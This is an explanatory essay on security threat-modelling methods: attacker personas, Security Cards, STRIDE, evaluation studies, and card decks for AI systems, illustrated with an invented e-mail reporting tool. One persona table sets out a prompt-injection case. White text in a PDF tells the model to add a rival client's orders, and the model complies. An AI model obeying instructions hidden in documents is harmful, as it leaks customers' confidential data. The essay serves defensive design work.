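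Mike is based on Vitek Boden, who hacked the sewage control system of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia. A court convicted him of causing a release of sewage there in 2000.

Mike's story leads to more specific requirements than "protect the control system" would. Since he has genuine equipment, the pumping stations need a way to reject commands from a stolen radio. Someone should investigate whenever an alarm stops working. Since he wants the leaks to look like malfunctions, engineers who see repeated faults should consider sabotage.

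Mead's list of misuse cases is less helpful as a model for counting threats. Only the last of the four items releases sewage, and the other three prepare for it, so another analyst could record the whole list as one misuse case with four steps. Mike is also an easy example because the attack had already happened, whereas a team designing a new system usually has no court case to work from.

### A persona for the e-mail tool

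The persona below is also invented. It develops the salesperson's answers about rivals, former colleagues and telephone calls.

| Part | Karin, market analyst at a rival firm |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Her firm has lost a large client to the reporting company, and she will lose her bonus unless she wins it back. |
| Goals | She wants to see what the client is buying and use it in a sales pitch, without the client or the reporting company noticing. |
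| Skills | She knows the market and can write a convincing customer e-mail. She has read about hidden instructions in documents but cannot program. A former salesperson from the reporting company now works in her office. |
| Misuse case 1 | Karin registers a friend's shop as a customer. She sends in a PDF of ordinary sales figures, with a line of white text telling the model to include the client's recent orders. The model follows the instruction, and the orders appear in the shop's next report. |
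| Misuse case 2 | Karin's colleague tells her that sales staff change addresses over the phone. She rings them, claims to be the client's purchasing manager, and gives a new address. She reads each report that arrives, then forwards it to the client from an address resembling the company's. |

The misuse cases have the same goal but call for different defences. Restricting the report generation step's access to records would block the first. Sales staff could guard against the second by ringing the client back on the number they already have. An analysis limited to processes that use a language model, as Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' is, would probably overlook the second.

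Karin lacks the skills to break into the mail server, so the team would need another persona to consider someone who can. The four-part template has no rule for when to stop inventing personas, so the team would have to decide that too.

### What 108 students wrote about drones

In 2016 and 2017, researchers collected personae non gratae from 108 students in introductory information security courses, who worked in teams of three or four on a system of drones. According to Mead's 2018 slides, the students were undergraduates and graduates, including some returning practitioners or professionals. *Crowd Sourcing the Creation of Personae Non Gratae for Requirements-Phase Threat Modeling* (Spears, with Mead and others, 2017) mentions only undergraduates, so it may have used only part of the collection. It describes the drones' task as a rescue.

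The researchers sorted the students' entries into valid threats, several kinds of problem entries, and a "special" group. The problem entries combined multiple misuse cases, did not amount to a single one, or had nothing to do with security.

Valid threats formed the largest group, apparently 323 of the 505 entries in Mead's chart, or 64%. The 108 students would have made 27 to 36 teams of three or four, so the average team produced roughly 9 to 12 valid threats. Many of these must have overlapped, because all the teams analysed the same system. The percentage also does not show how many threats the students missed.

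One entry shows why threats are hard to sort. The attacker wants to ruin the company's reputation by crashing the lead drone into the site of a fire, and also to create a back door that bypasses flying restrictions. A reviewer could accept this as one threat with two parts or reject it as two misuse cases combined. The share of valid threats therefore depends partly on how strictly the reviewers applied their categories.

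The researchers also wanted to turn many overlapping personae into one set. Mead lists five steps, which might work as follows for the drones:

1. **Discover domain-specific concepts.** The researchers look for terms that matter in this system, such as "leader drone" and "base".
2. **Identify the attack targets.** Many of the students' attackers go after the lead drone, because the others follow it.
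3. **Display the attack mechanisms visually.** The researchers draw the lead drone at the centre of a web, with the attackers and their methods around it. One method is to intercept its communications and pose as the base.
4. **Merge individual threats into new personae.** For example, one new adversary could take over several ways of cutting the drone's communications.
5. **Check for redundancy.** The researchers remove anything that the new set still contains twice.

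Spears describes the process as a mix of machine learning and visualisation. *Visualising personas as goal models to find security tensions* adds that the researchers mined the text of the personae for potential threat models.

Merging personas makes a large collection easier to read, but it could remove useful differences. An angry engineer and an angry activist might both want to crash the lead drone. The engineer may have a password that the company can revoke, while the activist may need to jam a radio signal. If the merged persona includes only the target and the anger, the team could overlook the defence against one of these attacks.

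The study offers little evidence on whether this happens. Mead acknowledges that it used only one scenario, that the students were not necessarily IT professionals, and that the researchers presented a single example without evaluating it quantitatively. Spears calls the work a proof of concept. The study shows that a class can quickly produce hundreds of usable threats, but it doesn't show that the merged set is better than what one experienced team would write.

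### Familiar villains

The students' attackers included a vengeful drone engineer, a greedy and bored pilot, an angry activist, and a world-famous hacker seeking recognition. These are stock characters, which supports the objection that vivid personae fix a team's attention on familiar villains. A team that has spent an hour on a famous hacker may never consider the customer who shares his password with a colleague. According to Mead's course slides, teams using personae also kept finding the same subset of threat types.

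Shostack is cautious about modelling attackers. In *Attacker Lists*, an appendix to his textbook, he agrees that attackers make threats feel real, but says many projects have floundered because the models are hard to create. He supplies ready-made lists so that teams can try the approach without inventing their own attackers, and "fail faster" if it doesn't suit them.

A ready-made persona set can also help a team notice attackers it habitually overlooks. *Personas Non Grata*, by the design organisation Superbloom, offers ten characters, including a stalker, an abuser and a prankster. It leaves out the hacker because any of the ten could carry out a digital attack. For the e-mail tool, the set would lead the team to consider an employee who looks up a former partner's business in the customer records, which takes no technical skill.

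The Security Cards counter the problem by having a group consider many motives before it settles on one. Some of these motives are not malicious. The Access or Convenience card, for example, mentions people who get around a company's filters to read personal e-mail. At the reporting company, it might remind someone of a colleague who forwards customers' PDFs to a private account so he can work at home. The "unusual" and blank cards leave room for motives the makers did not think of.

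This reply has a weakness, because the group still ranks the cards. If everyone puts Money first and Unusual Motivations last, the discussion may return to the familiar thief. The group could avoid this by drawing a few motivation cards at random before writing a persona.

Imagining different victims may also help. Sim, Hugenberg and colleagues (2023) designed a teaching exercise that put marginalised and vulnerable groups at the centre of threat modelling. They found that computer security students became more likely to consider unique threats. This gives some support to the lesson plan's advice to sort the Human Impact cards first, although they studied students in a class, not product teams.

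Teams using the persona method therefore risk inventing familiar villains, particularly when they work without prompts. A familiar villain can still be worth including. Mike, a disgruntled former worker, is one of the most predictable characters in security, but his real counterpart did release the sewage.

### Accidents and model failures

Both methods also seem to assume a human adversary. Three of the deck's four dimensions, covering 33 of its 42 cards, describe "the adversary". Shevchenko and colleagues say the persona method focuses on the motivations and skills of human attackers. But Kafalı, Singh and Williams, in *Toward Normative Threat Models to Prevent Misuse*, cite a 2016 US Department of Defense report as evidence that accidental misuse is common among breaches. A language model that invents a sales figure has no motive either, so the creators of Mike and Karin would have no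 reason to write about it.

The objection is weaker against the Human Impact cards, which do not require an attacker. The Financial Wellbeing card, for example, has a question about any "direct or indirect impact" the system might have on people's assets. A salesperson could answer that a customer might order too much stock because of a wrong figure in a report. That answer applies whether a rival planted the figure or the model made it up.

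The second question on the card is narrower, covering unavailable systems, unauthorised alterations and breaches of confidentiality. A broken mail server fits, even if nobody attacked it. An invented figure fits less well, because the model was authorised to write the report. A group that treats the second question as a definition of the first could still overlook the model's mistakes. Human Impact also gets only about a quarter of the sorting time in the lesson plan.

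According to Mead's course slides, personae non gratae help developers consider how people could abuse features "intentionally or unintentionally". The template gives little help with unintentional abuse, such as an employee sending a report to the wrong customer, because it starts with a motive and requires a plan for getting away with it.

In *From Persona Non Grata to Persona Imperitus*, Schooley and San Nicolas-Rocca (2025) propose combining attacker personas with user-centred design, which starts from the needs and habits of ordinary users. *Imperitus* is Latin for "inexperienced". They report that the combination can help designers identify a variety of risks and assess threats more comprehensively.

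For the e-mail tool, such a person might be Daniel, a fictional account manager who has to approve 50 reports before he goes home. He wants satisfied customers and knows their businesses well, but he cannot see which e-mail a figure came from. He approves a report containing an invented figure because the figure looks plausible. A team that considers Daniel might decide to link every figure to its source and limit how many reports one person approves in a day, changes it would be less likely to think of with a hostile persona.

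Daniel helps the team see the consequences of a model's mistake, but only if the team already knows that the model can make that mistake. If everyone assumes that the model copies figures correctly, they will give Daniel a different problem, such as a misspelt address. The team needs an engineer who knows how language models fail, or a list of such failures, before a non-technical colleague can work out whom those failures would hurt.

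## The Software Engineering Institute's comparison of the three methods

In 2015 and 2016, the Software Engineering Institute had teams use STRIDE, Security Cards and personae non gratae on the same systems and compared what they found. The US Department of Defense required threat modelling for systems it acquired, but organisations often did it informally and disagreed about how to do it. *Cyber Threat Modeling* (2016), a post Mead co-wrote for the institute's blog, describes it as an open question whether modelling types of attacker helps at all.

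### How the comparison worked

More than 250 people took part, ranging from novices to professionals in software engineering and cybersecurity. DePaul University, the University of Washington and the University of Utah taught them the methods. Each team learned one method and applied it to one system, then learned another and applied it to a second system.

One system was an application for aircraft maintenance data, and the other was a swarm of drones (Mead, Shull and colleagues, 2020, *Hybrid Threat Modeling Method*). The teams worked from the researchers' written descriptions of how each system would operate.

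Professionals also identified threats to the systems, and the researchers used their results as the reference list. For each method, the researchers counted how many threat types on that list the teams found, how many they missed, and how many false positives they reported.

A threat type can cover several threats. If "loss of contact with the base" were one type, a team that thought of one way to jam a drone's radio would score the same as a team that thought of five. The scores therefore reflect the range of threats a team considered, but not how thoroughly it examined each type.

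### What the teams found

The table combines the blog post with Mead's 2018 presentation, which gives the team counts.

| | STRIDE | Security Cards | Personae non gratae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 13 | 23 | 17 |
| Threat types found | Depended heavily on the team | Almost all, taking the teams together | A limited subset |
| Agreement between teams | Low | Low | High |
| False positives | Not many | Many | Fewer |
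| Suggested use | Teams with little security expertise | Projects that value a wide range of threats over consistent results | Analysts who already know which vulnerabilities matter |

No method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. Together, the teams using Security Cards found almost all the threat types, but each team found a different subset.

Suppose the reference list for the e-mail tool has 20 threat types. Ten teams use cards and find 6 types each, but the types differ from team to team, so together they cover 18. Ten other teams invent personas and find 5 types each, nearly always the same ones, so together they cover only 7. A company that holds a single session would find 6 types with cards or 5 with personas, a small difference. Cards have a larger advantage when the company holds several sessions with different people and combines the results.

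The persona teams' consistency also doesn't show that they were thorough, because teams can agree by overlooking the same things. In the example, the company would miss 13 of the 20 types however many persona sessions it held. The blog post mentions a criticism that may explain the narrow results. A team working on a national security system may imagine a sophisticated attack by a foreign state and forget that the same state could start with a much simpler one.

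With STRIDE, the threats that teams reported seemed to depend on their members' background and experience. The researchers nevertheless suggest STRIDE for teams without much security expertise, because a checklist constrains what people report and so limits false positives. Fewer false positives would not imply that these teams find more of the real threats. If experience explains much of the variation, inexperienced teams may overlook the most.

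### When a false positive is a real threat

The blog post says that Security Cards "produced many false positives". Mead's later slides are less definite, describing "many threat types from outside our expert set" that may be false positives "or just unusual". The slides do not name the methods responsible, but the description fits the cards.

The difference matters because a team that thought of a threat missing from the professionals' list would have lost marks for doing what the cards encourage. A later analysis of a drone scenario in *Security Engineering* (Horowitz, Beling and colleagues, 2017) includes an attacker who sprays dark paint on a drone's camera. The attack is realistic, but professionals concentrating on radio links and software could easily leave it off their list.

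An invented example shows how much the reference list can affect a comparison. A card team reports 12 threat types, 6 of which are on a reference list of 20. A persona team reports 6, 5 of which are on the list. Reviewers then assess the extra items without knowing which method produced them. They accept 4 of the card team's 6 extras as real threats, reject the persona team's only extra, and lengthen the list to 24.

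| | Precision, original list | Precision, revised list | Recall, original list | Recall, revised list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card team | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Persona team | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The card team looks careless when measured against the original list, but against the revised list it is as precise as the persona team and finds twice as many real threats. The institute's slides and blog post do not describe a review of this kind, so it is unclear how many of the false positives were mistakes. Some probably were, since a group that follows the advice to keep illogical ideas will include a few mistakes.

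Horowitz and colleagues, including Mead, later suggested a related check for the institute's hybrid method. They would compare the ideas a team discards with an "oracle dataset" of threats to see whether any were real. The check is worthwhile, but the oracle would need the same kind of review. Otherwise, an unusual threat that both the team discarded and the experts missed would count as a correct rejection.

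Later work did not always repeat the caution in Mead's slides. In a 2018 white paper evaluating methods for systems that combine software and hardware, Shevchenko and colleagues write that Security Cards produce a high number of false positives, without mentioning that some of these may be real threats. They also take their error rates for STRIDE from a different study, so a reader who uses the paper to compare the three methods is comparing scores based on different systems and reference lists.

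### Group sizes, order and the version of STRIDE

The team counts add up to 53, which would account for the 250 participants if each team had about five members. The counts therefore probably show how all the teams did on one of the two systems. If so, the results for the three methods come from different teams, and differences in the teams' skill could look like differences between the methods.

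Unequal group sizes also favour Security Cards on the measure where they did best. Suppose that the methods are equally good and that any team has a 10% chance of finding a particular threat type. The chance that at least one of *n* teams finds it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ:

- 13 STRIDE teams: 75%
- 17 persona teams: 83%
- 23 card teams: 91%

The card teams would seem to cover the most threat types, and would have a longer combined list of false positives, simply because there were more of them. The researchers could correct for this by repeatedly drawing 13 of the 23 card teams at random and averaging the results. The number of teams does not explain the narrow results for personae, because there were more persona teams than STRIDE teams.

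The order in which teams learned the methods could also have affected their results. After a session sorting cards about motives, a team might still be thinking about motives when it turned to STRIDE, and it would have had more practice. Researchers usually control for this by having equal numbers of teams use the methods in each order, but Mead's slides do not describe how the institute assigned methods, systems or order. If each team followed the two-system plan, none used all three methods.

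Two of the three partner universities had invented one of the methods themselves: DePaul invented the persona method and Washington invented the cards. Instructors there may have taught their own university's method with more skill or enthusiasm than STRIDE. Neither the slides nor the blog post explains who taught which method.

It is also uncertain which version of STRIDE the teams used. Mead's description of the methods under study lists a "lightweight STRIDE" variant adopted from the Ford Motor Company. According to the blog post, Ford itself had adopted such a variant, but the post doesn't mention whether the teams used it. If they did use a lighter version, the results would not transfer directly to STRIDE-per-element, because skipping parts of the system could have lowered their scores, or sparing people some tedious work could have raised them.

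The timing of the exercise may also have put STRIDE at a disadvantage. The institute was interested in the early stages of a project, when a team is still settling requirements and design. Mead notes that STRIDE suits a slightly later stage, when the team can draw data flow diagrams. Teams starting from a written description would have had to invent some of the detail in their diagrams, and teams with different diagrams would report different threats. Some of the variation that the researchers attribute to the teams' backgrounds may therefore have come from differences in their diagrams.

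These problems weaken the ranking of the methods much more than the finding that teams missed most of the valid threats. That finding does not depend on comparing groups, and it is consistent with the low recall that Scandariato and colleagues measured for STRIDE.

### Comparisons since 2016

The researchers emphasised that theirs was "just one study" and wanted others to replicate it before anyone made strong claims. The experiments on STRIDE's two variants support their caution, because the variant that did slightly better in the first experiment did slightly worse in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*.

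In their 2018 white paper, Shevchenko and colleagues wrote that no comprehensive study covered all twelve methods they were evaluating, and that they could "only speculate" about how effective the methods were. Other head-to-head comparisons have covered different sets of methods. Tuma and her colleagues compared versions of STRIDE. Earlier, Sindre and Opdahl compared misuse cases with attack trees, which are diagrams of the ways an attacker could reach a goal. Their experiment tested only one part of the persona method.

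Neither of the institute's two systems included machine learning. In her 2021 slides, *Threat Modeling Research and Machine Learning*, Mead proposes future research that would apply several methods to systems that use it and learn which are effective, perhaps by giving one of the earlier examples "a machine learning twist". In 2026, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared three methods on a working AI system, but all three start from a diagram. None of these studies compares cards or personae with STRIDE on a system that contains a machine-learning model.

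The 2016 results don't reliably predict how the methods would perform in a test on an AI system. The researchers had no reason to check whether a method helps people notice poisoned training data or instructions hidden in a document. Teams using the cards might again find the widest range of threats, since the deck's questions about people and consequences apply to any system, but they might also miss every attack on the model, because the deck has no examples of prompt injection.

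Drawing up a reference list would also be harder for an AI system, because experts' knowledge of attacks on models goes out of date quickly. Professionals who listed threats to a text-processing system in 2016 would probably not have included prompt injection, so if a team had foreseen it, that answer would have been counted as a false positive. Researchers repeating the comparison today would need to review unexpected answers and perhaps score the teams again a few years later.

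### What happened after training in New York

The institute counted threats on paper, and its participants did not have to defend the aircraft application or the drones afterwards. Stevens, Votipka and colleagues measured what happened after threat modelling in a working organisation in *The Battle for New York*. They trained 25 people at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city's government against digital attacks and had not used threat modelling before.

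The study ran from June to November 2017 and used the Center of Gravity method, which comes from military strategy. The analyst states the organisation's objective, lists the assets that support it, and picks the one that all the others depend on. The analyst then works out what that asset does, what it needs to do it, and what could make those needs fail. Only after these steps, the analyst considers who or what could cause the failure and plans defences.

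In the e-mail tool, the central asset might be the report generation step, which depends on reliable customer records. A hidden instruction in a record could make them unreliable. The method covers accidents as well as attacks, so its list of threats can include both poorly trained staff and foreign hackers. It treats every threat as having the same motive, to exploit a critical vulnerability, so it leaves out the questions about revenge, money or curiosity that the card-based and persona-based methods start with.

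Participants had an hour of group training, then an hour-long individual session in which they applied the method to their own jobs. They answered surveys before the training, after the individual session, and 30 days later. Stevens and colleagues also analysed 120 days of the organisation's log data.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Found threat modelling useful in daily work after 30 days | 23 of 25 participants |
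| Had adopted its concepts in their daily routine after 30 days | 20 of 25 participants |
| Different mitigation strategies proposed | 147, of which 64% were new to the organisation |
| Areas in which participants identified new threats | 8 |
| Intrusion attempts blocked by the new defences | 541 |
| Hijackings of privileged accounts prevented | 5 |
| Previously unknown web-server vulnerabilities fixed | 3 |

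The new threats included weaknesses in physical access control and mistakes in configuration. Staff began to carry out their plans within a week, which may matter more than the number of threats they found. A team that finds five threats and fixes them all improves security more than a team with high recall that fixes none. The institute's results for personae might look better by this standard, because a short and consistent list is easier to act on, but the study did not measure whether anyone would do so.

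The New York results do not show that the Center of Gravity method is better than STRIDE, cards or personae. Stevens and colleagues could introduce only one method because the organisation wanted to limit the time its staff spent away from their duties. They call the study primarily observational, and it had no comparison group. Thinking hard about security for two hours, with any method or none, might have produced some of the same improvements. The participants were also volunteers who worked in digital defence, and they could put their ideas into practice far more easily than a class of students.

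Outcome figures also have limits. The count of 541 blocked attempts depends on how many attackers tried, and an intrusion that left no trace would not appear in the logs. A defence against a rare attack may show no benefit in 120 days. If the reporting company restricted the report generation step to one customer's records, its logs might look the same for years, even though the change would prevent one of the most damaging attacks on the tool.

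## Card decks for AI systems

The Security Cards have no examples of attacks on language models, but several newer decks do. Two of them, Elevation of MLsec and OWASP Cornucopia, follow the design of the card game Elevation of Privilege, whose suits are the six STRIDE categories. According to Shostack + Associates' *Elevation of Privilege Game*, Shostack created the game in 2010 after hearing the researcher Laurie Williams describe Protection Poker, a game for ranking security risks.

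### How to play Elevation of Privilege

Before starting, players need a diagram of the system and a way to track the problems they find. *Elevation of Privilege (EoP)*, an online version of the game, recommends a whiteboard drawing that everyone accepts as reasonably accurate. In *Fast, Cheap, Good* (Shostack, 2022), the game's creator estimates that a session takes about an hour, with 5 to 15 minutes for drawing the diagram.

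Each suit runs from 2 to ace, and every card below the ace has a hint about a threat. Microsoft's *Elevation of Privilege* compares the rules to those of other trick-taking games. One player leads a card, and the others follow suit, discard a card from another suit, or play a trump. The highest trump takes the trick, or the highest card of the suit led if nobody plays a trump. Players read out their cards, try to connect each threat to something in the diagram, and write down the threats that apply.

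Suppose an engineer, a salesperson and a lawyer from the reporting company play one trick. The hints on the cards are real, but the players' answers are invented. The engineer leads the 3 of Information Disclosure, about error messages that contain sensitive details, and says that when the PDF processing step fails, its error message quotes the file. The salesperson follows with the 6, about hidden data a user has forgotten, such as tracked changes. She remembers that account managers sometimes correct a report by hand, starting from another customer's file. The lawyer plays the 8, about information that leaks through search indexes and logs, but does not know whether the tool keeps logs. The engineer says that it logs every e-mail in full.

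The lawyer's card wins because it is the highest. But the salesperson's threat may be the most useful to the company, since the engineers had never heard of the hand-corrected reports.

### A format and a list

The Security Cards use cards to start an open discussion, whereas Elevation of Privilege uses them to take players through a fixed list of threats organised by STRIDE category. Its Denial of Service suit is the most systematic example. Shostack (2014) explains in a textbook appendix, *Elevation of Privilege*, that he built cards 3 to 10 from three properties: whether the attack affects a client or a server, whether the attacker is logged in or anonymous, and whether the effect stops when the attacker leaves. Two options for each property give eight cards. A group that was only brainstorming might stop after thinking of someone flooding the mail server, but in the game somebody also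 has to consider an anonymous outsider who does lasting damage to a customer's dashboard.

Players can use an ace for any attack that no other card clearly covers. Shostack suggests that groups apply this rule leniently to players who aren't security experts and more strictly to those who are.

The game still checks less than STRIDE-per-element. Six full suits contain 78 cards, but the e-mail tool has 166 pairs of element and category, so players who connect each card to one place in the diagram leave at least 88 pairs unexamined. However, the cards give players a concrete hint where the STRIDE chart has only a tick.

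How much a hint helps depends on its wording. Several cards in the 2014 appendix refer to "ACLs" (access control lists), a term most lawyers wouldn't know. Later versions use "permissions" instead. They also add cards on attacks that drain a budget or a battery. The budget card suits the e-mail tool because a customer could run up the company's bill for the model.

Someone who has never heard of prompt injection would probably not discover it from the 2014 cards. The 2 of Repudiation comes close. It describes an attacker who passes data through a log to attack whatever reads the log. An engineer who already knew about prompt injection might think of a sentence saved in a customer record that the report writer later reads, but others would probably think only of logging software.

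### Elevation of MLsec

Elevation of MLsec is an unofficial extension of the game for machine-learning systems. Sørensen (2024) describes a deck of 48 risks and four wildcards. He began it at Kantega, a Norwegian technology company, to teach himself the subject.

Most of the deck's risks come from two analyses by the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, one of a generic machine-learning system (2020) and one of large language models (2024). The 2020 analysis sorts risks under nine components, from raw data to outputs, with a tenth heading for the system as a whole. A pack of cards has four suits, so Sørensen reduced the ten headings to four. He kept the four components that are things (datasets, inputs, models and outputs) and moved the risks of each process, such as training or evaluation, to the suit of a neighbouring component. He also added some risks from OWASP's list for language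 models. Kantega's *How can we secure AI systems with gamification?* describes the deck as a hand-picked selection that does not represent the institute's work in full.

The middle column below follows the product page for Agile Stationery's *Elevation of Machine Learning (ML) Security Card Game*. The questions are invented examples of how each suit could apply to the e-mail tool, not text from the cards.

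| Suit | What it covers | A question about the e-mail tool |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Raw data, training data and how a team assembles them | Could a customer's false sales figures end up in data that the company uses for fine-tuning? |
| Input | What the model receives when in use | Could a PDF contain instructions that the model follows? |
| Model | The learning algorithm, its evaluation and the finished model | Would the company notice if its supplier changed the model? |
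| Output | What the model produces | Who would notice an invented figure in a report? |

The game follows the rules of Spades, except that Dataset is always the trump suit. This is an odd fit for the reporting company, which rents its models and may never train one, so the Input and Output suits would be more useful to it. But trumps only decide who wins a trick, so the players can still spend most of their time on the other cards.

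Sørensen points out that a machine-learning system is usually part of a larger system, and that players can mix his deck with the original. For the e-mail tool, the combined deck would cover stolen passwords and unencrypted messages as well as attacks on the model. Sørensen's deck offers no controls, so players must work out their own response to each risk. Kantega suggests adding risks to the team's issue tracker where necessary.

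Sørensen tested the game on 39 Norwegian university IT students in their first to third year. After a short introduction, they played for an hour in five groups, and 26 of them then answered an anonymous poll in their own words. Six called the game instructive, five called it fun or engaging, and five found the game or its topic interesting. Six wrote that the rules needed a better explanation. One did not understand how arguing about a risk affected the score, and another could not tell whether a card's number was related to the risk on it.

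Because the poll was open-ended, these counts do not show what share of the players agreed; a student who wrote only about the rules may also have learned a lot. The game is meant for three to six players, but the groups had seven or eight, which may have added to the confusion. Sørensen does not report how many risks the students identified, and he cautions that the results may not carry over to practitioners or real projects.

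### PLOT4ai

PLOT4ai comes from privacy work rather than from Elevation of Privilege. Its creator, the privacy engineer Isabel Barberá, took some of its categories from LINDDUN GO, a deck that Wuyts, Sion and Joosen published in 2020 as a lightweight way to find privacy threats. The first edition, from 2022, had 86 threats. Agile Stationery's *PLOT4ai*, the sales page for that edition, lists three headings from LINDDUN GO (identifiability and linkability, unawareness, and non-compliance) and five new ones (technique and processes, accessibility, security, safety, and ethics and human rights).

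Seven months after that release, as Barberá (2025), in *PLOT4AI 2.0*, recalls, ChatGPT appeared and her deck needed a major update. Version 2.0 has more than 138 threats, including some for generative models and agents. The P has also changed its meaning. The PLOT4ai software package for the first edition expands the name as "Privacy Library Of Threats", and the newer entry in a catalogue of AI tools, OECD's *PLOT4AI*, has "Practical" instead. The eight current categories are:

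- data and data governance
- privacy and data protection
- bias, fairness and discrimination
- safety and environmental impact
- cybersecurity
- ethics and fundamental rights
- transparency and accessibility
- accountability and oversight

Most of these categories cover problems that can arise without an attacker. Under bias, the reporting company might ask whether the tool extracts fewer details from e-mails in clumsy English, so that foreign customers get worse reports. Under accessibility, it might ask whether a blind customer can use the dashboard. Under oversight, it might ask who can correct a report after a customer has acted on it. An analyst using STRIDE would have little reason to raise these questions.

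Each PLOT4ai card explains a threat and suggests ways to mitigate it, which makes the deck more useful than Elevation of MLsec to a team without a specialist. The threats are also available online with an assessment tool. A group can play the cards as a game, but Sørensen notes that this is not their main purpose.

Such a broad deck takes a long time to work through. At three minutes a card, a group would need about seven hours for 138 threats. The group could cover only a few categories instead, but engineers might choose data and cybersecurity, which they know best, and lose the main advantage of the deck. It would be better to let the lawyer and the salesperson choose some of the cards.

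There is little public evidence of how well PLOT4ai works. The OECD catalogue, which does not vet the tools it lists, lets users describe their experience with a tool, but nobody had done so for PLOT4ai. People may still use the deck, since few people who use a tool write about it in a catalogue.

### OWASP Cornucopia's companion suits

Colin Watson created OWASP Cornucopia in 2012 as a card game for working out the security requirements of a web application. In 2026, OWASP released a companion edition with six more suits, two of which cover large language models and agentic AI. Johan Sydseter explains in *Introducing a OWASP Game for threat modeling Agentic AI, Cloud, Devops, Frontend* that players can add a companion suit to the main deck or swap it for an existing suit. A team adding a language model to a website can therefore cover the new threats and most of the ordinary web threats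 in the same session.

The creators of both AI suits linked their threats to STRIDE, to MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI and to OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications. The OWASP list is important for the e-mail tool because it includes excessive agency and misinformation, and the three methods that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried on the tool found no threats of either kind. Players using the language-model suit may be more likely to find such threats, but the links don't guarantee it. Each card corresponds to something in the published lists, but some categories on those lists may have no card.

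Teams can also play online through OWASP's Copi website, which has more than 500 users a month. Elevation of MLsec has been available there since June 2025 (Sydseter, 2025, *OWASP Cornucopia version 2.3 release*).

### What players need and what they leave behind

The table compares the decks as a team might when choosing one for the e-mail tool.

| Deck | What players need to know | Threats it names | Record of the session |
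|---|---|---|---|
| Security Cards | What the system does and whom it affects | Kinds of harm, motive, resource and method | No form supplied |
| Elevation of Privilege | How to read a simple diagram; the hints supply some security knowledge | Specific attacks on software, by STRIDE category | A list of threats or bugs |
| Elevation of MLsec | Roughly how a model learns and produces output | 48 risks to machine-learning systems | Items for an issue tracker, without controls |
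| PLOT4ai | Varies from data handling to the rights of the people affected | More than 138, from attacks to unfairness | Results from an online assessment tool; the cards suggest mitigations |
| Cornucopia with an AI suit | The design of the feature the team is building | Web threats, plus threats to language models or agents | Security requirements, which a team can enter in its issue tracker |

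Players need to know more when the threats are more specific. A salesperson can respond to a Security Card about relationships without help, but may need an engineer to explain a card about training data. The explanation takes time, but it can also help them discover a problem, as when the lawyer in the example had to ask about the logs.

A list of threats leaves out much of what the group discussed. *The Moral-IT Deck* (2020) describes a deck on the ethics of information technology in general, and a way to record more of the discussion. Five groups tested the deck in workshops that lasted 2.5 hours on average. Participants laid the cards for their chosen risks on a printed board and stuck notes beneath them to explain their reasons. They placed cards for possible safeguards on the lines below, explained those too, and wrote down possible obstacles to them.

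For the e-mail tool, a group might record the risk that a report reveals a competitor's figures. The safeguard would be to give the report writer only one customer's records. The obstacle might be that some customers pay for a comparison with the rest of the market, which needs everyone's figures. An engineer who was told only the risk and the safeguard could build the restriction and break the comparison.

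### What people without security training contribute

In *Fast, Cheap, Good*, Shostack bases his case for quick methods on "light flaws", which people can find with little knowledge of security or with little knowledge of the system. He imagines a perfect examiner who finds every flaw that can be found with the knowledge available. If many flaws can be found with only a little security knowledge, the engineers who built a system can find them with a few hints, and the experts can concentrate on the rest.

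He judges a method by its cost, the expertise it requires and the quality of its results. He thinks researchers compare quick methods with the wrong alternative. Many organisations do no security work, so the alternative to an hour with a deck of cards is often no analysis at all, rather than a full STRIDE analysis.

One of his examples is a role-playing game called Security Fictions. A researcher plays an enemy of the system who wants, for example, to find out where a user lives. The participant plays an insider who helps the enemy, and has permission to set ethical concerns aside. A session takes between 15 minutes and an hour. In one, a user interface designer found a way to impersonate somebody with Unicode characters that people can mistake for others. The designer had no special training in security but knew what users would see on the screen.

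A team may play cards for an hour and then skip the thorough analysis it needed. Shostack replies that cheap clothes have not stopped people from buying designer clothes. But unlike a shopper comparing a cheap coat with an expensive one, a team cannot see the threats it has overlooked. Scandariato and colleagues' students, for instance, seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Shostack's reply works for a company that would otherwise do nothing, but less well for a hospital that might cancel a planned analysis.

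The idea of light flaws is also a hypothesis. Shostack calls his work "highly preliminary" and does not measure how many flaws in real systems are light. In AI systems, the proportion may depend on the kind of problem. For example, a salesperson could easily notice that two rivals must never see each other's figures, but few people would guess that noise in an image can change a model's answer.

None of these accounts describes non-technical staff using one of the decks on their own company's AI system. *Power and Play* (2024) comes closest. In that study, three company teams and one group of activists played *What Could Go Wrong?*, a game by Martelaro and Ju for four or five people. A prompt card names an automated technology, such as autonomous food delivery. Each player answers with a card naming a kind of user, an event or an unusual circumstance, such as a blind user, random crashes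 or locusts. The group discusses what could go wrong in each case, and one player picks the winning combination.

Players don't need to know how the technology works, so a salesperson could join in. But they discuss AI applications chosen at random, not the design of a system they are building. The researchers interviewed the players about how these conversations differed from their earlier discussions of AI ethics. Such interviews can show whether people talk more freely, but not whether they would find real threats to a particular system. A company could adapt the game by adding its own cards, such as a prompt for "automated market reports" and a response for "two customers who compete".

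### Enjoyment and awareness

Inger Anne Tøndel and her colleagues have studied security games in software projects more closely than the makers of the AI decks have studied their own games. In *Understanding challenges to adoption of the Microsoft Elevation of Privilege game* (2018), they followed several student projects that used the game. It helped the students discuss and learn about security, but seemed to have little effect on the software they developed. The time it took, how it worked and the relevance of its hints limited how far the students accepted it.

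Tøndel, Jaatun and colleagues (2019), in *Collaborative Security Risk Estimation in Agile Software Development*, then reported on Protection Poker. Its cards carry numbers instead of threats. Before each round of development, the team votes on how valuable the affected assets are and how far a planned feature exposes them to attack. In the version that most of the participants outside the graduate course played, the formula is:

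risk = sum of asset values × exposure

Suppose the reporting company plans to accept spreadsheets as well as PDFs. The team values the customer records at 80 and the accuracy of reports at 50, and sets the exposure at 70, so the risk is (80 + 50) × 70 = 9,100. New colours for the dashboard might score 20 × 20 = 400. The team can use these scores to decide which feature to examine first, though they have no meaning outside the project.

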